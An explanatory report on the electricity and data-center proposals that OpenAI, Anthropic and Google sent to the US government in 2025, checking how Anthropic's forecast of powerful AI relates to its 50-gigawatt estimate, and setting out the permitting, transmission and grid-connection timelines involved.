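# AI Labs' Requests for Power and Data Centers, and Their Forecasts of Advanced AI, in US Policy since 2025

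## What did the AI companies send to Washington, and when?

In 2025 the American companies that build the most capable AI systems asked the federal government to help them get electricity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Google each filed written proposals on power and data centers, the large buildings full of computer chips in which AI systems run. Most of their requests concerned faster permits, more transmission lines and quicker connection to the grid, and some concerned federal land and finance. In several filings, the companies also mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something close to it. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Anthropic gave a date by which such AI might arrive. The Trump administration took steps to speed up data center development in 2025 and 2026, but it is hard to establish whether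 the companies' forecasts had anything to do with them.

### The invitation to comment

Many of the filings answered a request for information (RFI), a formal federal invitation for public comment before officials write a policy. An RFI creates no rule and does not bind the government. The most important RFI came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. OSTP helps write national strategy, but it does not approve power lines or lease land.

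The process began on January 23, 2025, three days after President Trump took office, when he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed his science adviser, AI adviser and national security adviser to produce, within 180 days, an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance."

OSTP then asked the public what the plan should contain. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on February 6 (90 FR 9088). The foundation published it for NITRD, a federal coordinating office acting for OSTP. Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages by March 15. The notice listed about twenty possible topics, with data centers and energy near the top, and OSTP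 encouraged respondents to suggest "concrete AI policy actions." OSTP did not ask when they expected advanced AI to arrive, so companies that gave forecasts volunteered them.

Each respondent also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution," so officials could copy a proposal into the plan without naming its source. NITRD's public archive holds 10,068 responses. Just Security, a law and policy site, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google called for energy reform, as did the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

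The Department of Energy (DOE) ran a smaller consultation. In April 2025 it identified 16 sites on its land that it might open to AI developers, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Poised to Fast Track AI Infrastructure Construction on Federal Land*. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) set a target of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, with responses due by May 7.

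### What a gigawatt measures

The filings measure electricity in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CNBC in November 2024 that American AI would need about 50 GW by 2030, or about 50 reactors' worth. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts total US generating capacity at 1,251 GW, so 50 GW is about 4 percent of it.

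A gigawatt measures the rate at which a plant can supply energy or a customer can draw it. Energy is that rate multiplied by time. A data center that drew a steady gigawatt through all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, and one that averaged 80 percent of that maximum would use about 7. The companies ask for capacity because the grid has to meet a data center's full demand whenever it comes. The distinction also matters when comparing countries. Much of the 429 GW of capacity that OpenAI says China added in 2024 was solar and wind, which produce far less energy per gigawatt over a year than a reactor does.

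AI companies use this power for training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, and inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) explains why the two place different demands on the grid. Developers do most of their largest training runs inside single data centers, where thousands of chips have to exchange results quickly, so training needs a very large power supply at a few places. Each use of a finished model takes little power by comparison, but the total grows with the number of users, and many applications work better when the computers are near the customer. Inference therefore suits a wider network of smaller sites.

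A handful of training sites might fit on federal land, with a few short transmission lines built for them. Inference at national scale depends much more on ordinary utilities and local governments. Anthropic divided its July proposals the same way, with one set for large training sites and another for the nationwide buildout.

### Permits, transmission and interconnection

A developer with money and chips still needs several kinds of approval, and no single level of government controls them all. Anthropic's report sorts them into permits, transmission approvals and interconnection.

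Federal, state and local authorities all issue permits, and each level can have both land-use and environmental requirements. States and localities control zoning, which Anthropic describes as one of the most common reasons that energy projects fail. The main federal review falls under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their own actions, such as leasing federal land to a data center. A project on private land may avoid NEPA review if it needs no federal money or approval. Agencies can shorten the process with a categorical exclusion, which exempts a class of actions from detailed review. Other federal laws on air, water and endangered species still apply, and state officials issue many Clean Air Act permits.

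State public utility commissions, which regulate electric companies, generally decide whether a developer may build a high-voltage line, even when the line crosses state borders. According to a figure Anthropic cites, new lines completed since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average. A line that runs entirely over federal land does not need state approval, and DOE's legal powers to take part in transmission projects may also displace state review.

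Interconnection is the study and approval needed before a power plant or a large user can connect to the grid. Utilities and regional grid operators run the process, within limits set by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission. Anthropic gives a typical wait of four to six years, but that figure is for power plants. Data centers connect as customers, and utilities and state regulators have traditionally handled those connections. In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to take a larger role in overseeing "large loads," which the proposal defined as customers using more than 20 megawatts (0.02 gigawatts).

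The White House can open federal land and tell agencies to speed up their environmental reviews. It can press FERC to issue a rule, but the commissioners decide. It has no power to rezone a county. Anthropic's July report focused on steps the executive branch could take without new powers from Congress. OpenAI also asked for a National Transmission Highway Act, which only Congress could pass.

### The order of events

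OpenAI published two blueprints before there was an RFI to answer. OpenAI (2024), a four-page infrastructure blueprint, came out eight days after Trump's election, and OpenAI (2025), a broader Economic Blueprint, came out a week before the inauguration. The Biden administration had already set up a task force on AI data centers after meeting the largest data center operators in September 2024. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), published in the administration's last weeks, recommended faster interconnection and categorical exclusions for transmission.

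Anthropic (2025) answered OSTP nine days before the deadline and was among the first technology companies to publish its answer, as Jones (2025) reported for Semafor in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. OpenAI (2025) and Google filed a week later. OpenAI's (2025) next submission, signed by its policy head, Chan Park, went to DOE and listed what the company would look for in a federal site, beginning with at least 300 buildable acres.

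The White House released the AI Action Plan, the administration's national AI strategy, on July 23, one day after the 180-day deadline (Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). Trump signed three accompanying executive orders, including one on federal permits for data centers. In September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) opened another consultation, on regulations that hinder AI, with its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI (2025) was probably responding to that notice when it sent OSTP a second letter, which also welcomed DOE's move at FERC a week earlier.

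| Date | Filing or federal act |
|---|---|
| November 13, 2024 | OpenAI publishes its infrastructure blueprint |
| January 13, 2025 | OpenAI publishes its Economic Blueprint |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, calling for an AI action plan |
| February 6, 2025 | OSTP's RFI on the plan appears in the Federal Register |
| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic answers the RFI |
| March 13, 2025 | OpenAI answers the RFI |
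| March 13, 2025 | Google answers the RFI |
| May 7, 2025 | OpenAI answers DOE's RFI on federal land |
| July 21, 2025 | Anthropic publishes *Build AI in America* |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan; Trump signs Executive Order 14318 on data center permits |
| October 23, 2025 | DOE directs FERC to consider rules for connecting large loads |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI sends its second letter to OSTP |
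| June 18, 2026 | FERC issues its orders on large loads |

Anthropic published its most detailed proposals two days before the Action Plan came out, too late for the published report to have shaped the plan, although officials may have heard the ideas earlier. The March filings came four months before the plan, early enough that they could have influenced it.

### The timeline argument and the rivalry argument

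The companies gave two main reasons for urgency. One, the timeline argument, was that government must act by a certain date because of when advanced AI is expected to arrive. For example, Anthropic wrote in its March filing that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027," and proposed building 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027. The company uses the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. In its web post about the filing, Anthropic went further and said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

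According to the rivalry argument, government must act quickly because China will otherwise take the lead, whenever advanced AI arrives. OpenAI opens its March filing with this argument, warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." The year 2030 is the date OpenAI gave for China's ambition, not a prediction of when anyone will build AGI.

Anthropic and OpenAI each made more than one argument, so the labels describe particular passages better than whole companies. In its July report, Anthropic contrasted American approvals, which can take years, with Chinese construction permits, which typically take three to six months. OpenAI described American AI as approaching AGI.

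It is hard to tell from a policy which argument influenced officials, because both lead to much the same requests. An official who thinks powerful AI is two years away will want permits issued faster, and so will one who has never thought about that but wants to stay ahead of China.

The administration also saw AI as a rivalry between countries before the companies filed, so on this point the companies were largely repeating what officials had said. The January order's stated aim was "dominance." The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) called the plan a first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance." About two weeks before OpenAI's March filing, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described AI as "a race that the United States must win" at an event with the company, and OpenAI quoted the remark back to his department in May.

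Overlap between a filing and the plan is weak evidence of influence. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect its own answer to the RFI. That may well be true, but CSET, a Georgetown University research center, says much the same of the respondents in general. There were more than 10,000 respondents, so most popular ideas will have had many supporters. The Biden White House's report had also included faster interconnection.

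Better evidence would be something in federal policy that the rivalry argument does not explain, such as a capacity target sized to expected training runs or a deadline that officials justified by when they expected powerful AI. A date alone is not enough. DOE's goal of having AI sites running by the end of 2027 is close to Anthropic's forecast, but the department could also have arrived at that date by working out how long a data center takes to build.

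## How did Anthropic get from powerful AI in 2026–27 to 50 gigawatts?

Anthropic's March 2025 filing gives a date for powerful AI, 2026–27, on page 2 and a figure for electricity, 50 gigawatts, on page 7, but does little to connect them. Anthropic based the figure on the power it expected leading companies to need for training and running their models. In July, it kept the 50-gigawatt figure, moved the deadline back a year and left out the date for powerful AI.

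### What Anthropic forecast

In the filing, Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI by four abilities. Such a system would have the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner, work alone for long stretches, and use whatever a person uses for digital work, such as a mouse, keyboard, video and the internet. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Anthropic summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

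A system must have all four abilities to meet the definition. A model that outdid most mathematicians but could not operate a laboratory would not qualify. The definition does not include electricity use, so a system would count as powerful AI whether its developer trained it with 200 megawatts or 5 gigawatts.

Anthropic stated the forecast with varying confidence. The filing's "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" gives only the early end of a range, so a system that arrived in 2030 would not contradict it. In the introduction, Anthropic wrote flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration," which ends in January 2029. Its web post gave a firmer date, citing *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

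Neither document gives a calculation for the date. The web post cites recent gains in capability and autonomy as evidence, including those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. The choice of wording matters a great deal to an energy planner, because a power plant that opens in mid-2028 would come more than a year too late for a system that emerged in early 2027, but in time for one that emerged at the end of the administration.

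### From 5 gigawatts to 50

In the energy section of the filing, Anthropic made a different forecast: by 2027, training a single frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) would require computing clusters drawing about 5 gigawatts (GW). Anthropic later said that the largest US nuclear plants reach only 4 to 4.5 GW. It expected several American developers to need about 5 GW each, so the country would have to add "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years, plus "substantial power" for inference (running the trained models). Anthropic suggested that the government consider a national target of 50 additional GW for the AI industry by 2027.

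Anthropic did not explain how it got from "tens" to 50 gigawatts, and it gave no number for inference. In the energy section, it did not mention powerful AI but cited the growing size of training runs, competition between developers, and the risk that American companies would move their work abroad.

In *Build AI in America*, its July report, Anthropic gave more detail and changed several of the numbers.

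| | March 2025 filing | July 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Power for one frontier training run in 2027 | About 5 GW | 2 GW |
| Power for one frontier training run in 2028 | Not given | 5 GW |
| National figure | 50 additional GW | At least 50 GW in total |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 |
| Type of statement | A target for the government to adopt | An estimate of what the industry will need |
| Arrival of powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Not given |

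Anthropic pushed both the 5 GW training run and the national deadline back by a year, and cut its estimate for a 2027 run by 60 percent. The part of the July report that sets out the figures does not explain these changes. Anthropic also made the new figures conditional, saying it expected to use sites of this size "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential."

Between March and July, the figure changed from "50 additional" gigawatts, a goal for new power supply, to "50 required", a forecast of demand. The government could adopt the goal and then miss it, whereas companies could meet part of the forecast demand from existing power plants with spare capacity. The new wording also slightly reduced the amount of data center capacity left to build. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electric power industry's research institute, EPRI, and the research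 group Epoch AI, American AI data centers had about 5 GW of capacity in 2025. Adding 50 GW would have brought the total to about 55 GW, while a total requirement of 50 GW leaves about 45 GW to build.

### Rebuilding the sum

The July report contains enough to reconstruct the total. Anthropic expected "a handful" of US companies to compete at the frontier in 2028, each with a 5 GW site for its most advanced training run:

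- Four companies at 5 GW each need 20 GW for training, and five need 25 GW.
- Inference needs about as much again, another 20 to 25 GW.
- Together they need 40 to 50 GW.

Anthropic gave a figure of 20 to 25 GW for training and wrote that many people expect inference to use "roughly as much or more." It did not add the two together, but if inference uses as much as training, the total is 40 to 50 GW. Anthropic's stated figure is "at least" 50 GW, which the total would exceed only if inference uses more power than training or a sixth company is included.

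Multiplying one run by five is reasonable. EPRI cites a forecast, reached by another method, that all AI training in 2030 will take about five times as much computing as the largest single run. The amount added for inference is much less certain, because companies divide their computing in very different ways. EPRI reports that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training in 2024, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing. Training was half of that total, so 20 to 25 GW of training would imply 40 to 50 GW overall, as in Anthropic's sum. Epoch AI's summary of its work with EPRI describes a roughly equal split between training, experiments and inference, which would imply 60 to 75 GW. Facebook reported in 2022 that training took 20 percent of its AI power and inference 70 percent, which would imply 100 to 125 GW, although EPRI regards those figures as outdated.

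The sum may also be too high. Recent frontier training runs have lasted about 100 days, and EPRI expects companies to put expensive clusters to other uses once a run ends. Its example is a 2 GW campus planned by Amazon and Anthropic, which could host a single very large training run, serve users, or train smaller models. If the same buildings handle training and inference at different times of the year, adding the full capacity for each counts some buildings twice. The sum is a fair estimate of scale, but it is too rough to show whether the need is 40 GW or 70 GW.

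### The outside estimates

In the July report, Anthropic introduced the 50 GW figure with other people's forecasts, then gave its own training figures. It cited three main estimates for 2028, but none measures exactly what Anthropic was estimating, which was total capacity for AI in the United States, including cooling.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip and data center industries, forecast 56 GW for AI in the United States and about 80 GW worldwide, according to Anthropic. These figures cover critical IT power, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* defines as the capacity available to servers and networking equipment, excluding cooling and losses in the building's electrical system. Adding the 25 percent overhead that SemiAnalysis uses in its worked example brings the US total to about 70 GW.

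RAND, a think tank, extrapolated from trends in chip production and arrived at 117 GW for AI worldwide. The American figure depends on what share one assumes. Anthropic noted that the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, and the International Energy Agency puts the share at 45 percent, which would give about 53 GW. EPRI cites a dataset of AI supercomputers in which the United States has 75 percent of the computing performance, which would give 88 GW.

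Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory prepared the third estimate for the Department of Energy at the request of Congress. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that US data centers of every kind would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. They then assumed that data centers use half of their capacity on average, which doubles the figures to the 74 to 132 GW that Anthropic quoted. At 80 percent, the same energy would require only 46 to 83 GW of capacity. EPRI's table of forecasts also shows how much the conversion can vary, listing the Berkeley estimate as 45 to 90 GW in one column and 74 to 132 GW in another.

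The Berkeley figures also include ordinary cloud computing, websites and company servers. AI alone would need 50 GW only if it made up 38 to 68 percent of the total, and Anthropic wrote that it would account for "the bulk."

| Estimate | Figure | Year | Area | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 50 GW | 2028 | US | AI |
| SemiAnalysis, as cited by Anthropic | 56 GW | 2028 | US | AI, excluding cooling |
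| RAND, as cited by Anthropic | 117 GW | 2028 | World | AI |
| Shehabi and colleagues | 74–132 GW | 2028 | US | All data centers |
| EPRI | More than 50 GW | 2030 | US | AI |

After these adjustments, most of the estimates Anthropic cited are at or above 50 GW, so it did not exaggerate what its sources had found. But their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three depend heavily on how many AI chips manufacturers will make and sell. If chip sales slow down, all three will be too high. RAND's projection rises especially steeply, from 68 GW worldwide in 2027 to 327 GW in 2030, according to its newsletter, *Policy Currents* (2025).

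Forecasts of AI's power demand also become outdated quickly. Anthropic cited a 2023 estimate by the equipment maker Schneider Electric that AI would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide in 2028. RAND's figure for the same year, published less than two years later, is at least six times as high. The Berkeley estimate has held up better so far. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put the central case for 2028 at 464 terawatt-hours, near the middle of the earlier range. They explained that each end of that range assumed that every uncertain factor would move in the same direction, which makes both ends unlikely.

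Some analysts think forecasts of American demand are generally too high. London Economics International (2025), a consulting firm, found that projected US data center demand exceeds what the world's chip manufacturers could supply, given what other countries will buy. It took this as further evidence that developers are asking utilities to serve more data centers than they plan to build. A company choosing between three towns may apply for power in all three, and a forecast based on applications would then count one data center three times.

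This criticism only partly applies to Anthropic. Its calculation starts from training runs, and Shehabi and colleagues counted equipment, partly to avoid including projects that had not yet chosen a power supplier. But the limit on chips applies to everyone, because a 5 GW site is useless without them. Anthropic's July report does not examine whether manufacturers could supply enough chips for five such sites by 2028.

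### Could one training run need 5 gigawatts by 2028?

Every part of Anthropic's 50 GW estimate scales with its assumption that a single training run will need 5 GW. Anthropic cited leading developers and other experts who expected a run to need that much between 2028 and 2030, and said its own projections agreed. It used 2028, the earliest year in that range, and did not publish its projections.

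EPRI and Epoch AI published their method, which shows where such a number comes from. The power a training run draws depends on how much computing it involves, how efficiently the chips turn electricity into computing, and how long the run lasts. More computing raises the power required. Better chips lower it, and so does a longer run, which spreads the same work over more days. The yearly growth factors combine as follows:

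growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

The computing used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. EPRI expects chips and number formats to improve efficiency by 33 to 52 percent a year, and runs to lengthen by 10 to 20 percent a year. Taking 40 percent and 15 percent as examples, the power needed for the largest runs grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.6, a year. That is also EPRI's central estimate, within a range of 2.2 to 2.9. EPRI expects power to grow faster than its historical rate of about 2.2 because runs cannot keep getting longer at the old pace. A developer that trains one model for more than a year risks losing to a rival that started later with better chips.

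The largest training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025. EPRI forecasts that a single run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Anthropic's July figure for 2028 is two and a half to five times as high as EPRI's. RAND's projection for 2028 was also lower than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic relied on RAND for the worldwide total. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reports RAND's projection that the largest training site might need as much as 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030.

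Going from 150 megawatts to 5 gigawatts is a 33-fold increase. The March filing roughly implied a two-year timeline, which would have required the power for the largest training run to grow almost sixfold each year. The July version allowed three years, which means growth of about 3.2 times a year, much closer to EPRI's range but still above it.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for a higher number. It knows its own plans, while EPRI worked from models that developers had already released, so EPRI's data lag behind current training by at least several months. EPRI also found companies planning clusters of 1 to 5 GW. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity for a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, closer to the historical trend than to Anthropic's path.

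With EPRI's figures, Anthropic's calculation gives a total well below 50 GW for 2028. Five companies with training runs of 1 to 2 GW each would need 5 to 10 GW for training, and perhaps 10 to 20 GW including inference. EPRI's estimates of total capacity are also lower for that year. If capacity grows from 5 GW in 2025 by 64 to 70 percent a year, two of the rates EPRI considered, it reaches 22 to 25 GW in 2028 and passes 50 GW only around 2030. EPRI's figures therefore imply a need for roughly the same buildout as Anthropic's, but about two years later.

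RAND's worldwide total is higher than EPRI's mainly because RAND expected more new capacity in 2025. EPRI assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide that year. RAND started from a similar figure but expected 2025 to add another 10 GW. EPRI calculated that the year's investment could buy that much but expected a delay before the new data centers opened.

Two years matter a great deal to the people who pay for power plants. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains that a forecast that is too high can lead to wasteful investment and higher bills for other customers, while one that is too low increases the risk of blackouts. Anthropic knew that makers of transformers and circuit breakers were wary of expanding because AI's demand for power "might flag," and in July it proposed federal loan guarantees for them.

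### What the arrival date adds

None of these calculations includes a date for powerful AI. A forecaster who expects it in 2027 and one who expects it in 2040 would calculate the same number of gigawatts for 2028 if both expected five companies to compete and computing for the largest runs to quadruple each year, and made the same assumptions about chips and inference.

The two forecasts do share a basis. Anthropic wrote in July that AI models' capabilities "continue to grow predictably" as developers use more computing and energy to train them. Anyone who expects that pattern to hold and companies to keep paying for larger training runs has a reason to forecast both more capable systems and higher demand for electricity. Both forecasts would be less plausible if larger runs stopped producing better models. EPRI calls that possibility a key uncertainty, though in 2025 it saw little evidence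 of a plateau. But the date forecast for powerful AI could be wrong by many years without changing the 50-gigawatt estimate, as long as companies kept scaling up.

In March, Anthropic projected a 5 GW training run by 2027, within the period when it thought powerful AI might emerge, so a reader could reasonably suppose that such a run would produce it. In July, Anthropic revised the projection to a 2 GW run in 2027 and a 5 GW run in 2028. If powerful AI arrived on schedule, it would come before anyone had used a 5 GW site. By Anthropic's numbers, then, the United States would not need the full buildout to create the first such system.

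The date could still matter in other ways. The simplest is that powerful AI might arrive later than 2026 or 2027. "As soon as" gives only the earliest date in the forecast, and Anthropic's broader forecast covered the whole administration. If powerful AI took until late 2028, capacity that opened earlier that year could help train it. This explanation fits the evidence best, but it relies on the broader, vaguer forecast and gives no special weight to 2026 or 2027.

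Companies would also keep training new models after one of them had built a system as capable as a Nobel laureate, and a country that led in 2027 could fall behind in 2029 if its developers ran out of electricity. In the March filing, Anthropic asked the government to prepare for both the development of powerful AI and the "new technological landscape that emerges afterward." Power that arrives in 2028 would serve that later period. This is a good argument for continuing to build, but it applies to every generation of models, so it would hold just as well if the first powerful system came in 2030.

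The date matters more for deployment. The size of a "country of geniuses" depends on how many copies data centers can run at once, and each copy uses power. If a system with all four of the abilities Anthropic described appeared in 2027, businesses and agencies would probably want far more inference in 2028 than they otherwise would. Anthropic's estimate does not include that jump. It projects that inference will use about as much power as training or more, which others were predicting without assuming powerful AI. If the calculation had taken the date into account, the inference figure should have been higher, or at least given separately.

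Anthropic's argument in March was mainly about where AI would be developed. It warned that without enough electricity, American developers might have to delay work or move it overseas, and that some authoritarian governments were already offering them abundant cheap power. Models trained or stored in such countries would be easier to steal, and a foreign government could cut off access to them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work Anthropic cites, reached a similar conclusion by looking at power supply. It judged a roughly even split between training and inference to be the most efficient. On that basis, even if most American AI power went to training, most training might still have to take place abroad unless the country built power plants faster.

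The models' expected abilities do matter to this argument, because officials would worry far more about where a company keeps a system that can do the work of leading biologists and computer scientists than about where it trains a mediocre chatbot. A nearer date makes the question more pressing, but it also weakens the case for the 2028 sites, which would open too late to train the first powerful models. They could still host later versions and additional copies. Anthropic warned that delays could drive developers abroad. Electricity prices are unlikely to do so, since SemiAnalysis ranks American electricity among the cheapest in the world.

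Anthropic's July report made the same case without repeating the forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or 2027, or the four-part definition. It relied on national security, economic growth and competition with China. The 2028 date in the report came from an infrastructure forecast: Anthropic expected shortages to begin "significantly limiting domestic AI operations" that year.

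## Why did Anthropic say permits had to be finished by 2026?

Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and it worked backward from that date. In its July 2025 report, it estimated that a frontier training site would take 18 to 24 months to build. Developers generally cannot start building without permits, so a site that opens in 2028 needs them in 2026. This reasoning is sound for permits, but a data center also needs transformers, a power supply and a grid connection. These can take longer than permits, and the federal government has much less ability to speed them up.

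### Counting back from 2028

The 2026 deadline is approximate, because it depends on how long a site takes to build and when in 2028 it opens. A site that takes two years to build and opens on January 1, 2028, would need its permits by January 1, 2026, less than six months after Anthropic published the report. A site that takes 18 months to build and opens on the last day of 2028 would need them by mid-2027. At the end of the report, Anthropic set targets of June 2026 for finishing environmental review and early 2028 for finishing construction.

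The construction estimate is reasonable. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. At the slowest pace, a developer would have had to break ground by about May 2025 to open before the end of 2028. Large campuses can also open in stages (Epoch AI records separate dates for first power and for reaching 1 GW), so a developer that missed the deadline for part of a campus could still use the rest.

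By the same calculation, the 2 GW site that Anthropic expected to use for a training run in 2027 needed its permits in 2025, so new federal policies would have come too late for most sites of that generation. The deadline also depends on the demand forecast, but not on the forecast date for powerful AI. Under EPRI's figures, demand would reach 50 GW around 2030, so developers would have until 2028 to get their permits.

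### A 2-gigawatt site on the calendar

The table gives a timeline for a hypothetical developer who starts planning a 2 GW site in July 2025, with new power plants to supply it. Anthropic gave no overall average for how long permits take, so the middle column assumes two years. The other durations come from Anthropic's report.

| Step | Finished at usual durations | Finished with Anthropic's changes |
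|---|---|---|
| Permits | July 2027 | June 2026 |
| Data center, 18–24 months after permits | January–July 2029 | December 2027–June 2028 |
| Grid connection for the power plants | July 2029–July 2031 | July 2027–July 2028 |
| New transmission line | After July 2035 | Early 2028 |
| Grid components, if ordered in July 2025 | July 2028 | July 2028 |
| Grid components, if ordered after permits | July 2030 | June 2029 |

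The steps overlap, so the site is fully operational when the last one finishes. At the usual durations, the site opens between 2029 and 2031 if it needs no new transmission line, and after 2035 if it needs a typical one. The ten-year average for lines somewhat overstates the delay because it includes long interstate projects. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a Google-funded study of grid connections, notes that a utility can replace the wires on an existing line in as little as two to three years.

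With all of Anthropic's changes, the site can open in mid-2028, but only if the developer orders transformers and circuit breakers about a year before it has permits. If it waits for the permits, it will not have the equipment until mid-2029. Anthropic described its dates as targets, not forecasts, and assumed that supply and financing problems would cause no significant delay.

### Federal land and environmental review

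Anthropic's most direct way to avoid zoning was to build data centers on federal land, where state and local land-use permits are not required. It proposed that the Departments of Defense and Energy lease sites to developers, mainly in the West, near areas where the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) could lease land for power plants. A federal lease makes a project subject to NEPA, but Anthropic thought this was worth accepting because the federal government can speed up its own reviews and has little control over a county's.

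It suggested several ways to shorten those reviews:

- **Programmatic review.** Agencies would study the general effects of data centers before choosing any sites, then rely on that study for each project. BLM had already done this for solar power on more than 30 million acres.
- **Categorical exclusions.** The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 lets one agency adopt another's exclusions. Anthropic pointed to an Air Force exclusion for projects similar to earlier ones with insignificant effects, which BLM might use for geothermal plants.
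- **National security exemptions.** Agencies would write these into their own NEPA rules, with a wider scope than the existing exception for emergencies.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* had strengthened agencies' discretion over the scope of NEPA reviews. Other laws are harder to bypass. The Endangered Species Act has a national security exemption, but agencies must first complete the required consultations. Anthropic suggested exploring whether a Clean Air Act exemption for federal contracts, loans and grants might cover data centers on leased land. It found no exemption that clearly applied under the Clean Water Act or the National Historic Preservation Act, so it advised avoiding wetlands and historic sites.

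Developers can also look for a state where it is easier to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that companies are planning gigawatt-scale sites in places like Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of its own data centers in Texas, New York and elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). The first were to open during 2026. If each took 18 to 24 months to build, construction on most of them would have had to start by mid-2025, before any of the reforms in the report could take effect. Those sites may be much smaller than 2 GW, but they suggest that permits were not stopping every project.

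### Transmission and grid connection

To avoid state review of transmission lines, Anthropic proposed routing them entirely over federal land or using Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which lets DOE build, finance or operate lines in partnership with private companies. The legal argument for using Section 1222 comes from DOE's 2016 findings on an application by Clean Line Energy Partners, a transmission developer. DOE reasoned that a state can regulate a federal agency only if Congress has waived the agency's sovereign immunity, its protection from state control. Because the 2005 act contains no such waiver, DOE concluded that it could approve a line in place of the state.

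Section 1222 covers only states where the Western or Southwestern Area Power Administration, both federal power agencies, operates. Section 40106 of the 2021 infrastructure law gives DOE similar partnership powers and a $2.5 billion credit line for transmission. Anthropic wanted DOE to invite proposals publicly and to limit any override of the states to lines several dozen miles long within a single state.

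Interconnection has a later deadline because developers can begin construction without it. Anthropic wanted to cut the wait from 4–6 years to 2–3 years. Utilities could study projects in batches, automate their reliability tests, auction places in the queue, or give faster connections to customers who agree to use less power on peak days.

If that failed, Anthropic identified two powers that might let the federal government require a connection:

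- **Section 101 of the Defense Production Act** lets the president give priority to goods and services that support national defense. Anthropic interpreted "services" to include grid connections.
- **Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act** lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one that a sudden increase in demand causes. The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days.

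The Federal Power Act is poorly suited to a site that will operate for many years, because investors would depend on a new order every three months. Neither power would supply the missing equipment. An order can move a project to the front of the queue, but the utility still has to build the substation. Anthropic recognized part of this problem and suggested issuing any requirement well before it took effect, to give utilities time to change their procedures.

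### Why the deadline favored executive action and solar power

The report was published only eleven months before June 2026. A new law would have had to pass Congress, and agencies might then have needed to write rules. Anthropic therefore treated legislation, such as a narrow NEPA exemption for data centers on federal land, as an extra. It judged even some existing powers too slow. DOE can designate transmission corridors where it has substantial authority to speed up permits, but the required studies made a designation unlikely to help by 2028.

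The deadline also narrowed the choice of power plants. Anthropic estimated that solar farms take 8 to 24 months to build and that batteries usually take less, so both could be ready by January 2028. Geothermal plants would need until late 2028 because developers must first explore and test the underground resource. Large gas plants take two to three years to build, so they would also be ready in late 2028, several months after the data center's target date. The six months allowed for leasing in the gas schedule may be optimistic, because that figure is based on a BLM policy for oil and gas drilling leases, not leases for power plants.

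New nuclear plants could not meet the 2028 deadline. The Trump administration had ordered regulators to decide on reactor applications within 18 months, so a company that applied in July 2025 could expect a license in January 2027 and would then have less than two years to build the reactor. Anthropic called this impractical, though it supported federal financing for nuclear power in the longer term.

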